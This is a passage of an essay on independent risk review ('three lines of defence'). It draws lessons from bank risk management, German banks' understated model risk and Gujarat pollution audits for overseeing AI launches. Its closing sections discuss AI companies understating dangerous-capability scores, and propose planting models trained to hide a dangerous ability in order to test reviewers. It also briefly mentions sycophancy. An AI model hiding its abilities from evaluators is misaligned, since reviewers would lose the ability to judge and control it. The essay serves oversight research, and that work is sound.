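A firm might hope to get the benefit of a second line more cheaply by asking one person at each launch meeting to argue against the launch. Laboratory experiments give this idea partial support. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups in which some members had to criticise the others' plan with groups that looked for agreement. The groups with critics made better recommendations, but their members were less satisfied and less willing to accept the decision.

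In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared people playing devil's advocate with people who really disagreed. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking in their groups, possibly because colleagues find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know the speaker has to make it.

These experiments used short tasks and measured the quality of ideas and decisions, so they can't show that dissent prevents harm. They do help explain Berg's result. Berg calls the bank's risk managers devil's advocates, but they weren't role-playing. The bank held them responsible when too many loans defaulted, so they had reason to mean their objections.

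### Approved models that were still wrong

German banks give a less encouraging example, in which approved models understated risk for years. From 2007, rules let large banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against possible losses. If a model predicted a lower chance of default, the bank could hold less capital, which saved it money. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and the banks' risk staff had to keep validating it.

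*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested these models by comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Supervisors approved the models gradually, so for several years some loans fell under the new rules and others did not. A manufacturer might borrow from two banks that both estimated its chance of default, but the estimate affected capital at only one of them. For the same borrower in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined capital. By the paper's rough calculation, banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital if the rules had used actual default rates instead.

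Honest error doesn't explain the pattern well, because estimates were lowest where banks gained most from a low estimate, such as when they were short of capital. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests they knew the estimates were too low. The gap was still there when the data ended in 2012. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the models underestimated default rates by an average of 0.5 to 1 percentage points, which is a large error given that most of these borrowers had less than a 1% chance of default.

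The validators may have kept the estimates from being even lower. The study couldn't test this because it had no unreviewed models for comparison and no record of what validators said inside the banks. But the case shows that two layers of approval can leave a large error in place when the bank profits from it.

Most of the gap came from new loans, and the banks didn't cut their estimates for existing customers when a model was approved. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A reviewer who checked a model's design on the day it was approved might have found nothing wrong. Two later checks would have worked better, one comparing predictions with actual defaults every year and the other comparing the risk the bank reported with the interest it charged.

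### Criticisms of the three lines, and the replies

Critics can point to many bank scandals since the 1990s. *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) lists four weaknesses in banks' risk controls. Banks reward first-line staff more for profit than for controlling risk. Second-line staff work so closely with the business that they may adopt its views. They also often lack the skill to challenge complex models, partly because the first line pays better. Internal auditors may examine the wrong areas.

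Two examples show how controls can exist and still fail. At Société Générale, control staff opened several inquiries into Jérôme Kerviel's trades. He gave false explanations that nobody challenged forcefully enough, so he kept his unauthorised positions for more than a year. At UBS, internal auditors found weaknesses at the trading desk that held the bank's US mortgage investments, but took months to finish their report.

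Arndorfer and Minto suggest treating outside auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line that shares information with internal audit. Schuett cites the objection that more lines would overcomplicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators want them. The UBS case suggests another objection, because the bank's auditors had already found the problem and it needed faster reporting more than another layer of review.

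Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya asked in *Three lines of defence* (2018) whether the three lines model creates a false sense of security. They report the argument that spreading responsibility for risk reduces accountability: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is" (quoted in Schuett). Defenders can point out that the IIA's version makes the first line responsible for the risk on paper, but Pernell and colleagues' result suggests that people may not behave accordingly.

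The second line also depends on the first for information. In interviews published by Enterprise Risk (2020), a magazine for risk managers, some practitioners pointed to a gap in knowledge between the first and second lines. A reviewer who runs new tests depends less on what the product team chooses to share, though the team will still know the system better.

Supporters of the three lines model also criticize it. In a review, the standards body FMSB credits the model with drawing attention to risk but blames it for duplicated work, disputes over who is accountable and knowledge that stays inside one team, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, *FMSB publishes spotlight review on the three lines model*. Banks told Risk.net, in *The three lines of defence*, that placing risk controllers inside business teams had been expensive and had left the first line top-heavy.

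Supporters of the three lines of defence model usually argue that firms have never really tried it. Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that advises banks on risk, argued in 2015 that firms adopt the model without trusting it, and that this reluctance is the main reason it disappoints. Schuett argues more mildly that past scandals are only weak evidence against the model, because the banks involved may have implemented it badly. He adds that its popularity is equally weak evidence in its favour, since firms may keep it out of habit.

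The defence that failures come from bad implementation has some support. American banks with powerful risk officers tended to be safer, while forcing banks to appoint an officer had no measurable effect. But if every failure counts as bad implementation, no result could be evidence against independent challenge. A firm that wants to test the claim has to write down in advance what good implementation means, such as how many reviewers it needs, how much time they get and who can overrule them. If serious failures continue at the same rate after the firm has met those conditions, it can no longer blame bad implementation.

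### What review costs

Even a good review turns away some things that would have gone well. Berg's figures give a sense of how many. Suppose loans near the boundary would default 5% of the time without review and 2.5% with it, and that review turns a third of them away. The loans turned away must then have a default rate of about 10%, because:

(2/3 × 2.5%) + (1/3 × 10%) = 5%

About nine in ten of the refused borrowers would have kept up their payments for at least two years. The bank was probably still right to refuse them. A 10% default rate over two years is about 5% a year, and the bank expected to lose roughly 31% of the loan in a typical default. That makes an average loss of about 1.5% a year, which is more than the bank's margin of about 1%. But the refusals saved the bank far less than the halved default rate suggests, and the families who would have paid got no loan.

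Refusing or delaying a sound AI system also causes harm. While reviewers spend six weeks on the lender's complaints assistant, customers wait longer for replies. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how many of the systems under review are dangerous.

Suppose a firm reviews 100 systems a year at $20,000 each. Its reviewers stop 80% of the harmful systems, each of which would have cost the firm and its customers $2 million. They also wrongly delay 20% of the sound systems, and each delay costs $100,000.

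| | 10 in 100 are harmful | 1 in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | $16.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Cost of holding up sound systems | $1.8 million | $2.0 million |
| Cost of the reviews | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Net result | Gain of $12.2 million | Loss of $2.4 million |

The economic argument for tiering is that the same reviewers do a lot of good in one case and waste money in the other.

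The cost of paperwork is harder to estimate. German banks that used their own models often had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters that needed constant validation. This was so expensive that only the largest banks chose the new rules. Those banks then held less capital and increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. A demanding review process can therefore favour the firms that can afford it, even when it doesn't make their models more accurate.

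People also change their behaviour when someone checks them. Berg cites experiments by Falk and Kosfeld in which people made less effort once they felt controlled, and a study by Brown and colleagues in which loan officers responded to risk controls by inflating their own judgements of borrowers. An AI product team might similarly test less because it expects the second line to catch problems, or write documents to satisfy the reviewer. The second line could review a year of launches and stop requiring documents that never changed a decision, unless someone would need them after an incident.

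Better review can be cheap, as it was in Gujarat. Proper audits cost about $400 more per factory each year, and the repeat measurements added $180. Duflo and colleagues valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per factory, using the taxes that China and Colombia charge on the same pollutants. They called the estimate tentative and could not rule out that the reform had no net benefit after counting the factories' own costs.

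### What carries over to AI

Schuett doubts that findings from other industries would transfer easily, because AI companies concentrate on research and their products can cause a wider range of harm. The findings about incentives seem more likely to transfer than the effect sizes, because the incentives don't depend on the product. A product manager with a launch bonus has much the same reason to overlook a problem as a loan officer paid by volume, and an evaluator who wants another contract is in the same position as Gujarat's auditors. But the fact that risk managers halved a bank's defaults is no reason to expect a second line to halve an AI company's failures.

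Measurement is the larger obstacle. A mortgage defaults or it doesn't, and the bank knows within two years. Berg's bank also had thousands of similar loans. The number of cases a study needs rises steeply as the harm becomes rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that review lowers a failure rate from *p* to *q*, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many cases in each group:

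*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

| Failure rate without review | With review | Cases needed with review, and again without |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | About 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | About 47,000 |

No AI company will release 94,000 frontier models, so nobody will learn this way whether review prevents catastrophes. The lender, at 60 reviews a year, would need more than 150 years to complete enough reviews for even the second row. Novel harms are even harder to study, because a researcher has to know what to count. Before April 2025, a researcher studying OpenAI's launches would probably not have counted sycophancy.

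Ordinary failures at large companies are easier to study. If Meta randomly assigned 10,000 low-risk product changes to human reviewers and 10,000 to its automated process, it would have more than enough cases to detect a halving of a 1% failure rate. A big bank could instead use Berg's method, comparing systems whose tiering scores fall just above the cutoff for deep review with similar ones just below it, which get a light review. The bank could count the customer complaints and emergency fixes each group produced in the following year, although it would need many systems close to the cutoff.

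The German banks' experience may be especially relevant to AI companies' frontier safety frameworks. A low estimate of default risk let a bank hold less capital, and a low score on a test of dangerous abilities lets an AI company release a model sooner and with fewer safeguards. Where that incentive exists, reviewers shouldn't rely only on the official score. They can compare it with what the company says about the model elsewhere, just as German banks' interest rates showed how risky the banks thought their borrowers were. If a company's sales staff tell security firms that a model is excellent at finding software flaws, but the company rates that ability as modest in its safety report, a reviewer has reason to investigate.

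Gujarat's reforms would be harder to copy in full. Engineers there could check an auditor's work by measuring emissions from the same chimney in the same units. Two evaluators testing whether a model could help make a weapon may use different methods and disagree without either being dishonest. A regulator or industry body could still assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, which would remove one reason to distort a report. But without agreed methods, it would struggle to tie their pay to accuracy.

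For rare harms, a company can at least measure whether its reviewers notice problems. Duflo and colleagues mention the economist David Rahman's proposal for checking on a monitor, which is to create a known discrepancy and see whether anyone reports it. A shop might put an extra $20 in the till and see whether the cashier mentions it. An AI company could train a test copy of a model to hide a dangerous ability, or remove a safeguard from it, and send it through the normal review without telling the reviewers. The company would stop each test just before release. If the reviewers caught 17 of 20 such faults, the board would have a useful measure of their skill. If 10 of those 17 models were cleared for launch anyway, the board would also know that the problem was something other than the reviewers' skill.
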